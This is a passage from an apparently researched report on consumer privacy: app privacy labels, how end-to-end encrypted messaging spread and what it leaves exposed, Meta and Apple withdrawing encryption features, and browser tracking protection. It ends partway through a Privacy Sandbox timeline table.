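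Alsahdi and colleagues also emailed 7,000 developers and interviewed 19 of the 128 who replied. Most of those who replied worked alone or for small companies. Developers typically said they had changed their labels because they had added advertising or other outside code, or because Apple required it. One updated the label only to avoid being sued or rejected by Apple. Another found filling it in as hard as doing taxes. Several were unsure what data the outside code in their apps collected. But some saw the label as a way to advertise their app as private, and one wanted people to be able to search the store for apps that collect nothing.

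Pressure from Apple may have done more than pressure from buyers. The share of apps that had ever changed their label rose from 2.9 percent in May 2023 to 5.2 percent in January 2024, and reached 9.6 percent by November 2025. The increase began around the time Apple announced privacy manifests, files that suppliers of third-party code also fill in. Apple's development software can combine these files into a report, which one developer used to correct a label. The timing may be a coincidence, and the changes did little to bring labels into line with privacy policies. In Apple's main label categories, 11,596 apps' labels moved closer to their privacy policies and 9,942 moved further away.

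Alsahdi and colleagues write that it is unclear whether Apple verifies labels. They suggest that Apple compare each label with the software's privacy report when a developer submits it, and flag any differences. This would catch honest mistakes about outside code if the supplier's declaration is accurate, but not deliberate omissions.

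## Encrypted messaging: how it spread and what it leaves exposed

End-to-end encryption is harder for a company to cheat on than a privacy label, because the company carrying the messages doesn't have the keys to read them. A developer who writes a false label can go on collecting data, because the label doesn't limit what the app does.

### How phones keep the keys

Each phone creates a secret key, which never leaves the phone, and a matching public key, which the company's servers pass on to other users. Two phones can use these keys to agree on a shared secret without sending it.

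Suppose Ana's and Ben's phones both use the numbers 5 and 23, which anyone may know. Ana's phone picks the secret number 3, works out 5³ = 125, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 10. Ben's phone picks 7, works out 5⁷ = 78,125 and sends the remainder, 17. Ana's phone then raises 17 to the power of 3, and Ben's raises 10 to the power of 7. Both results leave a remainder of 14 when divided by 23, so both phones now have the number 14, but the company has seen only 10 and 17. With numbers this small, the company could find the secrets by trial and error, so real messengers use a related calculation with numbers about 77 digits long.

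The phones use the shared secret to scramble their messages. In the Signal protocol, developed by the messenger Signal, the phones keep replacing the keys during the conversation, so someone who steals today's key can't unlock last month's messages.

The company could still cheat by giving Ana its own public key instead of Ben's, reading Ana's messages and passing them on to Ben. WhatsApp and Signal let users detect this by comparing a 60-digit code, which won't match if someone has swapped a key. Even if few people compare codes, mass spying is risky. If users check one conversation in 1,000, a company that swapped keys in 10,000 conversations would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of escaping notice, while a company that spied on a single conversation would have a 99.9 percent chance.

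Researchers can also examine the app, because the encryption happens on a phone they own. By contrast, when Kollnig and colleagues studied the tracking prompt, they could see what apps sent but not what tracking companies did with it on their servers. The Signal protocol's code is also public, and Open Technology Fund, an American body that helped pay for its development, argues that public scrutiny makes it more secure. WhatsApp uses the same protocol, but the rest of its app's code is secret, so researchers have to take the finished app apart, and an update could change the app. That is harder than reading Signal's code, but much easier than inspecting a company's servers.

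### How default encryption spread

| Service | Encrypted by default since | Users |
|---|---|---|
| iMessage | 2011 | 1.3 billion (press figure) |
| Signal | 2014 | 40 million (press figure) |
| WhatsApp | April 2016 | over 1 billion in 2016, over 3 billion in 2025 (company) |
| Facebook Messenger | December 2023, for personal chats | 1 billion in 2016 (company) |
| Texts between iPhones and Android phones | May 2026, still rolling out | no figure |

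The figures for iMessage and Signal are some years old and come from an Engadget article quoted in Pixel Envy's *WhatsApp Is the World's Default Communication App*. Even allowing for growth since then, Signal reaches a tiny fraction of the people WhatsApp does.

WhatsApp began encrypting messages on Android in 2014 and took until April 2016 to cover every kind of phone it supported, including old Nokias and BlackBerrys. In *WhatsApp's Signal Protocol integration is now complete* (2016), Moxie Marlinspike, who founded Signal's developer, Open Whisper Systems, explained that once a user's app knows that a contact's app can encrypt, it refuses to send that contact an unencrypted message. This stops an attacker from tricking the app into turning encryption off.

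Facebook added encryption to Messenger in 2016 as an opt-in feature called Secret Conversations. Signal reviewed and approved the implementation, but Facebook took another seven years to make encryption the default. Meta has since withdrawn encrypted chats from Instagram.

Texts between iPhones and Android phones lacked encryption until this year. RCS, the format that is replacing SMS, now supports it, and Apple's *End-to-end encrypted RCS messaging begins rolling out today in beta* (2026) describes encryption as on by default. But both people need recent software and mobile carriers that support it. In the United States, AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon supported it from the first day, according to Engadget's *iOS end-to-end encrypted RCS messaging begins rolling today in beta*. Because encryption depends on carriers, RCS messages will probably never all be encrypted, according to Daring Fireball's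 *iOS 26.5 Includes Beta Support for End-to-End Encrypted RCS Messaging* (2026). Users have to look for a lock icon to know whether a chat is encrypted.

### Was competition the cause?

Work on encrypted messaging began before Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about government surveillance, the most common explanation for its spread. Apple launched iMessage in 2011, and Marlinspike's team had been working on its own protocol since about then, according to *Open Whisper Systems partners with WhatsApp to provide end-to-end encryption* (Marlinspike, 2014). Few ordinary people wanted heavy protection for their messages before the disclosures, according to *Why WhatsApp's Encryption Embrace Is a Landmark Event* (Meyer, 2016). The disclosures may have made WhatsApp want encryption, but they can't explain why a free, well-tested protocol was nearly ready for it to use.

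WhatsApp's founders gave a more personal reason. In the 2016 announcement, *end-to-end encryption*, Jan Koum wrote about growing up in the Soviet Union, where people could not speak freely. Companies tend to describe their motives flatteringly, but this account fits what Koum's co-founder, Brian Acton, did later. He left WhatsApp and in 2018 put $50 million into a new nonprofit foundation to run Signal.

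Encryption also cost WhatsApp very little. The app carried no advertising at the time, so it had no revenue from reading messages to lose, and Open Whisper Systems had already done much of the difficult work. Most companies that sell privacy have to give up money to provide it, like the honest seller in the lemons example, who gives up $4 per user.

There is less evidence that rivalry drove WhatsApp to encrypt messages. It was already the world's most popular messenger by then, and it had grown for other reasons. *How WhatsApp Took Over the Global Conversation* (2026) describes how the founders hired speakers of Portuguese, Indonesian and Spanish and made the app work on the cheap phones common in Africa and South Asia. Hundreds of millions of people who had chosen WhatsApp for such reasons got encryption without asking for it. Rivalry may still have played a part, since WhatsApp's managers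 may have worried about Telegram, which launched in August 2013 and advertised its security.

Meta's decision to encrypt Messenger is harder to explain by public demand or competition, since the company had WhatsApp's example from 2016. After Mark Zuckerberg announced in 2019 that Meta would extend encryption to its other messengers, the American, British and Australian governments asked it to hold off.

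RCS is different because neither Apple nor Google could encrypt conversations between iPhones and Android phones alone. Google had encrypted messages between Android phones for years (Weber, 2026, *End-to-end encrypted RCS messaging begins rolling out today*). It had campaigned publicly for Apple to adopt RCS, and Apple agreed in November 2023, while European regulators were considering whether to make it open iMessage to rivals. EFF's Encrypt It Already campaign can at most have hurried the two companies, since by EFF's own account they were delivering on a promise they had already made.

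Researchers can't separate these causes as they can with the tracking prompt. Each company made its decision once, for all its users, so there is no comparison group. The main evidence about motives is what the companies chose to publish. The timing suggests that people moving to more private products had little influence on these decisions. iMessage had been encrypted for five years when WhatsApp finished adding encryption, and for twelve when Messenger followed. Telegram still doesn't encrypt ordinary chats end to end.

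Signal's success as a competitor mattered little to the spread of its protocol. Its own app has a small market share, but the protocol protects billions of people because Signal gave it away to larger rivals.

### What companies can still hand over

Encryption hides what people write but not whom they write to. In January 2021 the FBI prepared a guide to what its agents can legally obtain from messaging companies, and the transparency group Property of the People later published it. The table compares the guide's entries for WhatsApp and Signal.

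| Information | WhatsApp | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Text of messages | No | No |
| When the user registered | Yes | Yes |
| Contacts in the user's address book | Yes, with a search warrant | No |
| Other users who have this person as a contact | Yes, with a search warrant | No |
| Who exchanges messages with whom | Yes, in updates every 15 minutes | No |

Signal designed its service to keep only the time an account was created and the date it last connected. When a federal grand jury in Virginia demanded a user's records in 2016, Signal could supply only those two details.

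WhatsApp's metadata helped convict Natalie Edwards, a US Treasury official who leaked confidential bank reports to a BuzzFeed journalist. Investigators got an order to log her WhatsApp activity and saw roughly 70 messages pass between her phone and the journalist's in about 20 minutes, the night after an article appeared. They did not need to read any of the messages, so WhatsApp's encryption did not hide the source, even though it worked as advertised.

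Metadata is also commercially useful. In 2016, the year WhatsApp finished rolling out encryption, it changed its privacy policy to share far more data with Facebook for uses including advertising, as EFF pointed out in 2021. Meta could therefore give up access to message content and still learn more about WhatsApp users than before.

*An Empirical Comparison of Security and Privacy Characteristics of Android Messaging Apps* (2026) measured how much data three apps sent while open with the permissions they requested. Signal sent a median of about 3.5 kilobytes, Telegram just over 4 and Messenger more than 64. Only Messenger sent data in the background. The amounts don't show what the data contained, and some of Messenger's traffic may have served features that Signal lacks.

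### Backups and the phone itself

Many people back up their phones to the cloud, which can leave a readable copy of their messages with Apple or Google. According to the FBI guide, a warrant for an iPhone user's cloud backup may produce WhatsApp messages. WhatsApp began offering encrypted backups in 2021, but users have to turn them on. Similarly, Apple holds the keys to iPhone users' message backups unless they turn on Advanced Data Protection. Google encrypts the text of RCS chats in backups but not the photos and videos, according to EFF.

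A careful user can't prevent this exposure alone, because everyone in a conversation has a copy of the messages. If half of all users keep readable backups, there is only about a 3 percent chance that nobody in a group of five does. This is the same kind of externality that makes people buy too little protection. Companies made encryption the default for messages in transit but left protection of stored copies opt-in, so a company can truthfully advertise encrypted messages even though it or another company can read them in a backup.

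Encryption also doesn't protect messages from someone who controls the phone. In 2019 the Israeli firm NSO Group used a flaw in WhatsApp to put spyware on about 1,400 phones, where it could read messages as the phones' owners did. Signal has raised a similar concern about AI agents that can see everything on the screen.

Message notifications can leak data. *The Medium is the Message* (2024) examined what 21 Android messengers that make privacy claims sent through Google's notification service. Eleven leaked metadata such as names or user identifiers, and four leaked the text of messages. None of the apps specifically told users about the leaks.

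### Lawsuits over WhatsApp's promise

WhatsApp tells users that "not even WhatsApp" can read their personal messages. Several lawsuits now claim that this is false. *WhatsApp Encryption Lawsuits Against Meta* (Levine, 2026) describes two of them. Users outside the United States filed *Dawson v. Meta Platforms* in January 2026, and American users filed *Shirazi v. Meta Platforms* in March. Both cite unnamed whistleblowers and allege that some Meta workers could request a tool that displayed any user's messages. The Shirazi complaint adds that contractors from the consultancy Accenture, who reviewed flagged messages, had broad access to chats.

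Meta denies this and says it sees messages only in circumstances it discloses, such as when a user reports someone and the app forwards the last few messages for review. Such reviews could explain part of what the whistleblowers describe, since a contractor who read reported messages all day might conclude that Meta could read everything.

On 23 July Judge Rita Lin dismissed the Dawson case but let the plaintiffs refile. She ruled that the complaint did not sufficiently explain how the whistleblowers knew what they claimed, according to *Meta WhatsApp隐私案胜诉 法官驳回集体诉讼* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网. She also refused to penalise the plaintiffs, because the evidence did not completely rule out that the whistleblowers were right. The plaintiffs filed a new complaint in August, and Meta again asked Lin to dismiss the case. By 22 September both sides had submitted their arguments, and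 Lin had cancelled the October hearing and would decide from the documents.

The Shirazi case may never produce a public answer. WhatsApp's terms of service require American users to settle such disputes in private arbitration, and in July the court enforced that requirement. The Commerce Department had been looking into the allegations but abruptly closed its inquiry. Texas's attorney general filed a separate suit in May, according to Ars Technica's *Texas AG sues Meta over claims that WhatsApp doesn't provide end-to-end encryption* (2026).

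In *WhatsApp Encryption, a Lawsuit, and a Lot of Noise* (Cryptography Engineering), the cryptographer Matthew Green calls the central allegation "pretty wild". To read everyone's messages, Meta would need the app to send out either the keys or extra copies of the messages, and the code for this would be on billions of phones, where anyone could find it. The whistleblowers' claims are weak evidence by comparison, although secret access to a few chosen accounts is harder to rule out.

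Another suit concerns the data encryption doesn't cover. Attaullah Baig, WhatsApp's former head of security, says Meta retaliated against him for warning that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data, such as contact details and internet addresses. Meta disputes this and has asked the judge to permanently dismiss the fourth version of Baig's complaint, according to Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*.

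### The attempt to leave WhatsApp

In January 2021 WhatsApp told users to accept a new privacy policy or lose the app, which gave them a strong reason to look at rivals. EFF explained that the update changed little and that the extreme changes dated from 2016, but many people first learned from the pop-up how much WhatsApp shared with Facebook. After the outcry, WhatsApp postponed the deadline from 8 February to 15 May.

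People around the world downloaded Signal about 7.5 million times between 6 and 10 January, more than 40 times as often as in the week before, according to eMarketer's *WhatsApp*. They downloaded Telegram 5.6 million times in the same period. Telegram accounted for roughly four in ten of these downloads, although it protects ordinary messages less well than WhatsApp does, because it encrypts end to end only in its optional "secret chats". *Narratives* (2022) quotes users who recommended Telegram for privacy, and one who asked why only the secret chats had good encryption. Buyers who care enough to switch may still move to a worse product if they can't judge quality.

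Downloads don't show whether anyone left WhatsApp. *Caught in the Network* (2022), by Carla Griggio, Midas Nouwens and Clemens Klokmose, surveyed about 1,500 WhatsApp users. According to Aarhus University's summary, *Are we really free to choose how we communicate online?*, about 26 percent of respondents wanted to switch to other apps because of the update, but only a quarter of those succeeded, or about 6.5 percent of everyone surveyed. Only 0.5 percent, seven or eight people, uninstalled WhatsApp, so most of those who succeeded must have moved some conversations and kept WhatsApp for the rest.

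Griggio and colleagues' survey relies on what people said they wanted and did, and some who said they wanted to leave may not have wanted to very much. In Brazil, where nearly everyone who uses a messaging app has WhatsApp, 13.7 percent of people in another survey planned to stop using it, according to eMarketer. If they behaved like the people Griggio and colleagues surveyed, hardly any of them stopped using it.

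Griggio and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to network effects, meaning that a product becomes more useful to each person as more people use it. Suppose each contact you can reach on a messenger is worth 10 cents a month to you, and Signal's extra privacy is worth $1 a month. You have 60 contacts on WhatsApp, and five of them also use Signal. If you switch to Signal by yourself, you lose $5.50 a month in contacts and gain $1 in privacy. You gain overall only if more than 50 of the 60 use Signal. If all 60 switched with you, each of you would be $1 a month better off, but each is waiting for the others to switch.

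Installing a second app takes almost no effort, so downloads could rise sharply while hardly anyone left the app they already used. People also disliked having their contacts scattered across several apps, and missed features that the other apps lacked.

Network effects make it harder for users to leave a company that treats their data badly, which weakens the company's incentive to treat it well. WhatsApp kept nearly all of its users after a worldwide scandal over its privacy policy, and it kept the policy. Network effects also let a dominant company protect many people at once, as WhatsApp did in 2016 when it encrypted messages for more than a billion users.

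The EU's Digital Markets Act tries to reduce network effects by making the largest messengers exchange messages with smaller ones that ask. Platformer's *Three ways the European Union might ruin WhatsApp* reported that Will Cathcart, who runs WhatsApp, worried this could "break or severely undermine privacy". Encrypted RCS suggests that two rivals can connect their messengers without giving up encryption, though it took them years and still depends on the carriers. If you could message your 60 WhatsApp contacts from Signal, you could switch without losing any of them, but WhatsApp would still know whenever you messaged one.

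## Encryption withdrawn: Instagram messages and Apple's British cloud backups

Meta and Apple each offered end-to-end encryption as an opt-in feature and later withdrew it. Meta removed it from Instagram messages everywhere, though no law forbade the feature, and Apple removed it from cloud backups in Britain after a secret government order.

### What Meta promised and what it offered

In 2019 Mark Zuckerberg called encrypting all private communications "the right thing to do", according to Engadget's *Meta is killing end-to-end encryption in Instagram DMs*. In 2021 Meta's head of safety postponed the work until 2023, saying the company needed time to build stronger safety features. Meta still planned encryption "by default across Messenger and Instagram DMs" (direct messages) in a 2022 white paper quoted by EFF.

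Meta made encryption the default on Messenger in December 2023. On Instagram, users in "some areas" could turn it on, but only separately for each chat. EFF says turning it on took four steps and few people knew about the option. MacRumors' *PSA* (2026) reported that Meta quietly updated a help page in March 2026 to say the option would end on 8 May.

A Meta spokesperson said that "very few people were opting in" and that anyone who wanted encryption could use WhatsApp. The spokesperson did not give a figure.

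Sifaoui (2026) replies in *Built to fail* that low use was the expected result of how Meta designed the feature, so it can't measure demand. Suppose half of Instagram's users could turn encryption on, one in ten of those had heard of it, and a quarter of those who knew about it and wanted it completed the four steps. Then 1.25 percent of users would have encryption if everyone wanted it, and 0.125 percent if only a tenth did. Meta could truthfully describe either result as "very few people".

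The tracking prompt is a real example, because far more iPhone users refused tracking once apps had to ask than had previously opted out in settings.

Low use of opt-in encryption is a reasonable ground for removing the option, since the company has to maintain and test a second kind of chat, but a poor one for dropping a plan to encrypt everything by default. Default encryption would have protected people who never look at their settings. Meta had offered opt-in encryption on Messenger for seven years before making it the default there.

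Still, a badly designed option doesn't prove that many people wanted a better one. Most studies find that people will pay little for privacy, and Instagram users who cared most about encryption could already message their friends on WhatsApp or Signal.

### Child safety and other reasons

Meta also had reasons to want less encryption. Reuters' *Meta executive warned Facebook Messenger encryption plan was 'so irresponsible'* (2026) reported on internal documents from a lawsuit in which New Mexico accused Meta of exposing children to harm. In March 2019 Monika Bickert, Meta's head of content policy, wrote, "We are about to do a bad thing as a company." According to Platformer, Bickert also thought Meta was making "gross misstatements" about how well it could keep people safe under encryption, because it would no longer be able to look for child exploitation and report it to the police.

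Sifaoui cites an internal projection that default encryption could cut Meta's reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, by around 65 percent. The reports cover only what Meta detects, so this doesn't mean that abuse would grow by a similar amount. But it would leave investigators with far fewer leads. Meta can still review an encrypted message if someone in the chat reports it, though a child may be too frightened or too young to do so.

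DZRH, a Philippine broadcaster, reported that the Center and other child-safety groups object most to encryption inside public social networks, which put children in touch with strangers. Instagram is such a network, while WhatsApp mostly connects people who already have each other's phone numbers. That is a reason to treat the two apps differently, even if users want encryption equally on both.

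New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, celebrated the removal and credited the lawsuit, according to MLex's *New Mexico AG says Meta dropping Instagram encryption amid child-safety trial* (2026). In the same month, a jury found Meta liable for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms (Raghavan, Ferraro and colleagues, *The Next Saga in the End-to-End Encryption Debate*, 2026). Torrez had an obvious interest in taking credit, and Meta's statement mentioned only low use. But while on trial over child safety, Meta had little to gain from defending a feature that hardly anyone used.

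Sifaoui suggests two further motives. The first is compliance with the Take It Down Act, an American law that gives platforms 48 hours from a valid request to remove intimate images posted without consent. Platforms had to comply from 19 May, eleven days after Instagram's encryption ended. Nobody has established that the timing was deliberate, and Meta has kept encryption on WhatsApp. The second is advertising. Meta disclosed in December 2025 that what people say to its AI tools in private conversations may influence the advertisements they see. This is weaker evidence, because messages to Meta's AI go to Meta whether or not the rest of the chat is encrypted.

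If as few people used opt-in encryption as Meta said, removing it gave the company few extra messages to read and can't have done much to protect children, unless abusers were especially likely to opt in. Abandoning default encryption mattered far more, because it left Meta able to scan nearly all Instagram messages indefinitely.

### TikTok's case for unencrypted messages

TikTok has never offered end-to-end encryption and presents this as a way to protect users. *Your Instagram DMs are no longer encrypted* (Gioino, 2026) reports a spokesperson's claim that the lack of end-to-end encryption makes the platform "undesirable" to people who want to share illegal material. TikTok does encrypt messages in transit and in storage, as Gmail does, but it holds the keys. The company says only trained staff with a demonstrated need, such as a safety investigation, can read messages.

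Users have to trust TikTok to enforce that limit, because nothing on their phones prevents staff from reading more. The claim about deterrence is plausible, but offenders who avoid TikTok may use an encrypted app instead, which would make TikTok safer without making children safer overall.

Scanning messages could also prevent some fraud. Brian Long, who runs a company that trains organisations to resist AI-powered scams, told Gioino that a platform's safety team can warn people before they fall for a scam, but only if it can see the messages. Long's company profits from concern about scams, but his point is sound. A platform with less access to data usually has less opportunity to misuse it, but its users can be more exposed to harm from others.

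### How people reacted

Most of the recorded reaction came from organisations. Fight for the Future (2026), an American digital-rights group, led more than 50 groups in sending Meta a letter demanding default encryption on Instagram. The letter does not show how many users knew or cared. Hardly anyone uninstalled WhatsApp after its far more conspicuous privacy update in 2021, so it would be surprising if many people left Instagram over a setting few had found.

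Meta evidently doesn't expect the change to discourage people from messaging on Instagram. In November 2026 it was testing a separate app for Instagram messages in Turkey and Thailand (Bell, 2026, *Meta is testing Direct, a standalone messaging app for Instagram*).

### Apple's encrypted backups

At the end of 2022, Apple began rolling out Advanced Data Protection (ADP), an opt-in feature for data stored in iCloud, its online storage service. By default, Apple encrypts this data but keeps the keys to most of it, so it can help customers who lose access to their accounts and hand over data when it receives a warrant. With ADP, the keys to most data exist only on the user's own devices.

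Apple says that fifteen kinds of iCloud data, including saved passwords and health records, have end-to-end encryption by default. Advanced Data Protection (ADP) adds ten more, including photos, notes, files and phone backups. Apple keeps the keys to email, contacts and calendars whether or not ADP is on.

Apple had a reason unrelated to advertising to leave ADP off by default. Apple can't recover the data of ADP users who lose access to their accounts, so users must set up a recovery key or choose a contact who can help before they turn it on. Someone who turned it on without understanding this could lose all their photos.

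### The secret order

British law allows the Home Secretary to give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to help with investigations. The authorities still need a warrant to read a particular person's data. A company is not allowed to reveal that it has received a notice, according to *PI Apple TCN Challenge* by Privacy International, a campaign group that is challenging the system in court.

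The table draws on Privacy International's timeline, Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor* and the latest judgment, by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026). Only press reports describe the content of the two notices.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Home Office gives Apple a notice, reportedly covering users worldwide |
| February 2025 | The *Washington Post* reveals the notice, and Apple withdraws ADP for new British users |
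| April 2025 | The Investigatory Powers Tribunal refuses to keep Apple's legal challenge secret |
| August 2025 | Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, says Britain has agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data |
| September 2025 | The Home Office issues a second notice, reportedly limited to British users |
| October 2025 | The tribunal dismisses Apple's challenge because of a "change of circumstances" |
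| July 2026 | Apple brings a new challenge |
| 19 November 2026 | The tribunal confirms that the government has given Apple a notice |

Apple gave no reason when it announced the withdrawal, and repeated that it had never built a back door into its products and never would. Computer Weekly says Apple withdrew ADP rather than comply with the order, but Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, writes that Apple appears to have effectively complied by withdrawing it.

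The two descriptions largely agree on what happened. Apple did not weaken ADP but stopped offering it to new British users, so it holds the keys to their backups and can comply with a warrant. This would not have satisfied a notice covering users worldwide, because ADP remained available in other countries, but it comes much closer to satisfying a notice limited to British users.

The exception is British users who had already turned ADP on. Apple cannot turn it off for them, so it has told them that they will eventually have to turn it off themselves or stop using their iCloud accounts. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), MacRumors reported on 19 November 2026 that Apple had not yet set a deadline.

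### What the tribunal has still to decide

The November ruling concerned the government's argument that even confirming the notice's existence would harm national security. The tribunal inferred that officials had authorised the briefings behind newspaper reports about the notice, so confirmation would tell criminals and hostile states little they did not already know. As Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) points out, the government had also produced no assessment showing that the tribunal's April 2025 disclosures had done any damage. The content of the notice remains secret.

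The tribunal has not yet considered whether the notice is lawful. Apple and the government expect to argue that question in the first half of 2027, together with Privacy International, the civil-liberties group Liberty and two individuals who have brought their own claim. Apple disputes that the law lets ministers regulate the security features a company offers, and argues that the notice interferes with people's rights more than necessary.

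The government compares online data to a home, a parcel or a car, which police can search with a judge's permission. A spokesperson told Martin that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain the help it has given police for years. That fairly describes standard iCloud accounts, but Apple never had the keys to data that ADP protected. Liberty (2026) objects that a back door would endanger everyone's data, not just that of people under investigation.

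### Why both features were easy to remove

Meta needed only a help-page update and a short statement to end encryption on Instagram. Apple's withdrawal of ADP in Britain affected only people who had turned it on or might have wanted to. If ADP had been the default, Apple would have had to persuade almost every British iCloud user to change a setting, because it can't turn the feature off remotely. Making encryption the default therefore makes it harder to remove as well as more widespread. But defaults can't fully explain why other encryption survived, because it also differs in what it protects. Backups are especially useful to the police, and Instagram brings children into contact with strangers.

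The companies' business models also differ. Apple earns most of its money from selling devices, so it loses little by not being able to read backups, and privacy is part of its brand. It challenged the British government twice but kept selling iPhones in Britain. Meta sometimes supports encryption too. WhatsApp asked to join Apple's case in 2025, and the tribunal refused. Eight months later Meta announced the end of encryption on Instagram, where it had built much less around the feature.

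Customers had little power in either case. An Instagram user who wanted encryption could move a conversation to WhatsApp, but the other person had to move too, and Meta also owns WhatsApp. A British customer who left Apple over ADP might not have got better protection elsewhere, because the government can give a rival a similar notice. Companies are not allowed to reveal these notices, so customers could not tell a company that had quietly complied from one that had never received a notice. Apple's customers found out only because someone leaked the notice and Apple removed the feature openly.

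Britain reportedly narrowed the order after pressure from the American government. Donald Trump had compared the demand to "something that you hear about with China", and Gabbard presented the change as a victory for Americans' civil liberties. But an American who uses ADP and messages a friend in Britain may still leave a readable copy of the conversation in the friend's backup, because the friend can no longer turn ADP on.

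## Web browsers: tracking protection at Safari, Firefox and Chrome

People can switch browsers on their own, whereas switching to a more private messenger means persuading their friends to move too. Changing browser is free and takes a few minutes, and nearly every website still works. If customers can ever push a market leader to copy its more private rivals, browsers are a likely place for it to happen. Apple's Safari and Mozilla's Firefox began limiting tracking by default between 2017 and 2019. In January 2020 Google promised that Chrome, the most popular browser, would stop accepting the cookies that most web tracking relied on. Google gave up the last version of that plan in April 2025.

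### How third-party cookies work

A cookie is a short string of letters and numbers that a website gives to a browser, which stores it and sends it back on the next visit. Online shops use cookies to remember what is in a customer's basket. Websites also load images, advertisements and code from other companies, which can set their own cookies, known as third-party cookies.

WebKit's *Intelligent Tracking Prevention*, a post by the Apple team that builds Safari's engine, gives the example of someone who looks at gadgets on one site and later at dinner recipes on another. If both sites load something from the same tracker, the tracker can give the browser a cookie containing "A17" on the first site. The browser sends "A17" back on the second, which links the two visits. The team found popular websites with more than 70 trackers.

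A cookie does much the same job on the web as the advertising identifier does on a phone, except that each tracker has its own number for each person. Trackers therefore swap these numbers, a practice called cookie syncing. *SoK* (Vekaria, Beugin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 255 research papers, reports that 92 percent of web pages contain at least one third-party tracker.

### How Safari and Firefox limited them

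Safari had long blocked some third-party cookies. In September 2017 it added on-device software that looked for companies whose content appeared on many sites. For 24 hours after a user visited such a company's own site, the company's cookies worked everywhere, so that people could sign in to one site with an account from another. After that, Safari kept a separate set of the company's cookies for each site, which stopped the company from connecting the user's visits to different sites. If the user had not visited the company's own site for 30 days, Safari deleted the company's cookies.

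The 24-hour exemption favoured companies whose sites people visit every day. Facebook could still have tracked someone who opened it each morning, while an advertising firm with no popular site of its own lost its cookies. Apple removed such exceptions in stages, and in March 2020 Safari began blocking all third-party cookies by default. WebKit's *Full Third-Party Cookie Blocking and More* describes Safari as the first mainstream browser to do so. It also credits Google with starting the analysis that showed how trackers could exploit Safari's earlier, selective blocking.

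Mozilla announced in August 2018 that Firefox would block trackers by default (Vanian, 2018). It turned the protection on for new users in June 2019 and for everyone that September. Just before the September change, a little over 20 percent of users had it on, according to Mozilla's *Today’s Firefox Blocks Third-Party Tracking Cookies and Cryptomining by Default*. That figure includes new users who had received it automatically since June, so the share who chose it was smaller.

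At first, Firefox blocked only cookies from companies on a list of known trackers. In 2021 it introduced Total Cookie Protection, which keeps a separate set of cookies for each site. The tracker in the example would get "A17" on the gadget site and a different number on the recipe site.

### Where the trackers went

Trackers responded by using first-party cookies, which browsers treat as the website's own. A tracker can set these because its code runs with the site's privileges when the site includes it in its pages. Vekaria and colleagues report that nearly 90 percent of websites now have first-party tracking cookies, and that third-party code sets 96 percent of these cookies. They conclude that browsing without third-party cookies is largely indistinguishable from browsing before browsers blocked them.

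This may understate the change, because a cookie from the gadget site does not follow the user to the recipe site. To link the two visits, the tracker needs something they share, such as an email address, a fingerprint, or a tag in the link the user clicked. More than 70 percent of websites use tagged links to pass on user data. About one in ten of the 10,000 most popular sites have disguised a tracker's server as part of their own address. Google, Meta and TikTok also accept data directly from websites' servers, where neither browsers nor researchers can see it. These methods need more help from the website than a third-party cookie did.

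The table compares what the three browsers do by default, based mainly on the survey by Vekaria and colleagues.

| What trackers use | Safari | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party cookies | Blocked | Separate for each site | Allowed, except in Incognito mode |
| Cookies that code on the page sets as the site's own | Expire within seven days | No special limit | No special limit |
| Servers disguised as part of the site | Cookies expire within seven days | No protection | No protection |
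| Redirects through a tracker's site | Some protection | Some protection | Some protection |

These defaults don't show how much tracking gets through in total. Researchers usually test each defence separately, and much of their evidence comes from automated browsers that visit thousands of sites. *Beyond the Crawl* (2025) compared this method with ten weeks of real browsing by 30 people across 3,000 popular sites. The automated visits missed 45 percent of the sites where these people encountered fingerprinting, mainly because the software could not sign in, pass bot checks or trigger code that waits for a user to do something.

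### Firefox's defences against fingerprinting

Blocking cookies makes fingerprinting more valuable to trackers. Firefox has blocked known fingerprinting code for years. Version 145, released in November 2025, also hides or alters more of the details that other code can read, such as how many processor cores a computer has and how many fingers its touchscreen can detect at once. Firefox still reveals the user's time zone, because calendars need it.

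Mozilla measured the share of users whose browser had a unique fingerprint. With no protection, the share was about 64 percent, according to *What's New in Firefox 145?* (datawookie, 2025), which describes Mozilla's chart. Firefox's earlier defences cut it to 35 percent and the new ones in Firefox 145 cut it to 20 percent, according to *Firefox 145 launches with next-gen anti-fingerprinting protections* (Gülen, 2025).

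Mozilla's *Firefox expands fingerprint protections* presents this as halving the number of users whom fingerprinters can track, but trackers can also use fingerprints that aren't unique. If three people share one, a tracker can often tell them apart by their internet addresses. But Vekaria and colleagues report that 80 percent of fingerprints change within ten days, so even a unique one may not identify someone for long. Mozilla also ran the test itself. The new defences initially worked only in private windows and in the opt-in Strict mode, so most Firefox users did not get them at launch.

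### Google's promise and retreat

Google made its promise in January 2020, four months after Firefox began protecting all its users, and Computing's *Google to whack third-party tracking cookies* described it as following the moves by Safari and Firefox. This is the best evidence that rivals influenced Chrome. But unlike those rivals, Google made its promise conditional on first giving advertisers replacements, through the Privacy Sandbox project it had launched in August 2019.

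*Longitudinal Adoption and Deprecation of the Privacy Sandbox Web APIs* (Beugin, Barford and McDaniel, 2026) explains how these tools worked. With Topics, Chrome sorted the sites a person visited into categories of interest and told advertisers a few of the person's recent top categories, sometimes substituting a random one. With Protected Audience, a shop could ask Chrome to remember that someone had looked at its shoes. When that person later visited a site with advertising space, Chrome ran the auction for the space on their device. With Attribution Reporting, Chrome matched advertisements to later purchases and sent advertisers delayed reports with random errors added, so they could count sales without identifying buyers.

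Outside researchers found that several of the tools could leak data or allow tracking. Google did not release data for testing Topics until two years after it had turned the tool on for Chrome users. Other browser makers published rebuttals. Of the 13 main tools, Beugin and colleagues found only one that both Firefox and Safari had also built.

The table combines their timeline with the one in *Investigation into Google’s ‘Privacy Sandbox’ browser changes* by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator.

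| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | Google promises to end third-party cookies within two years |
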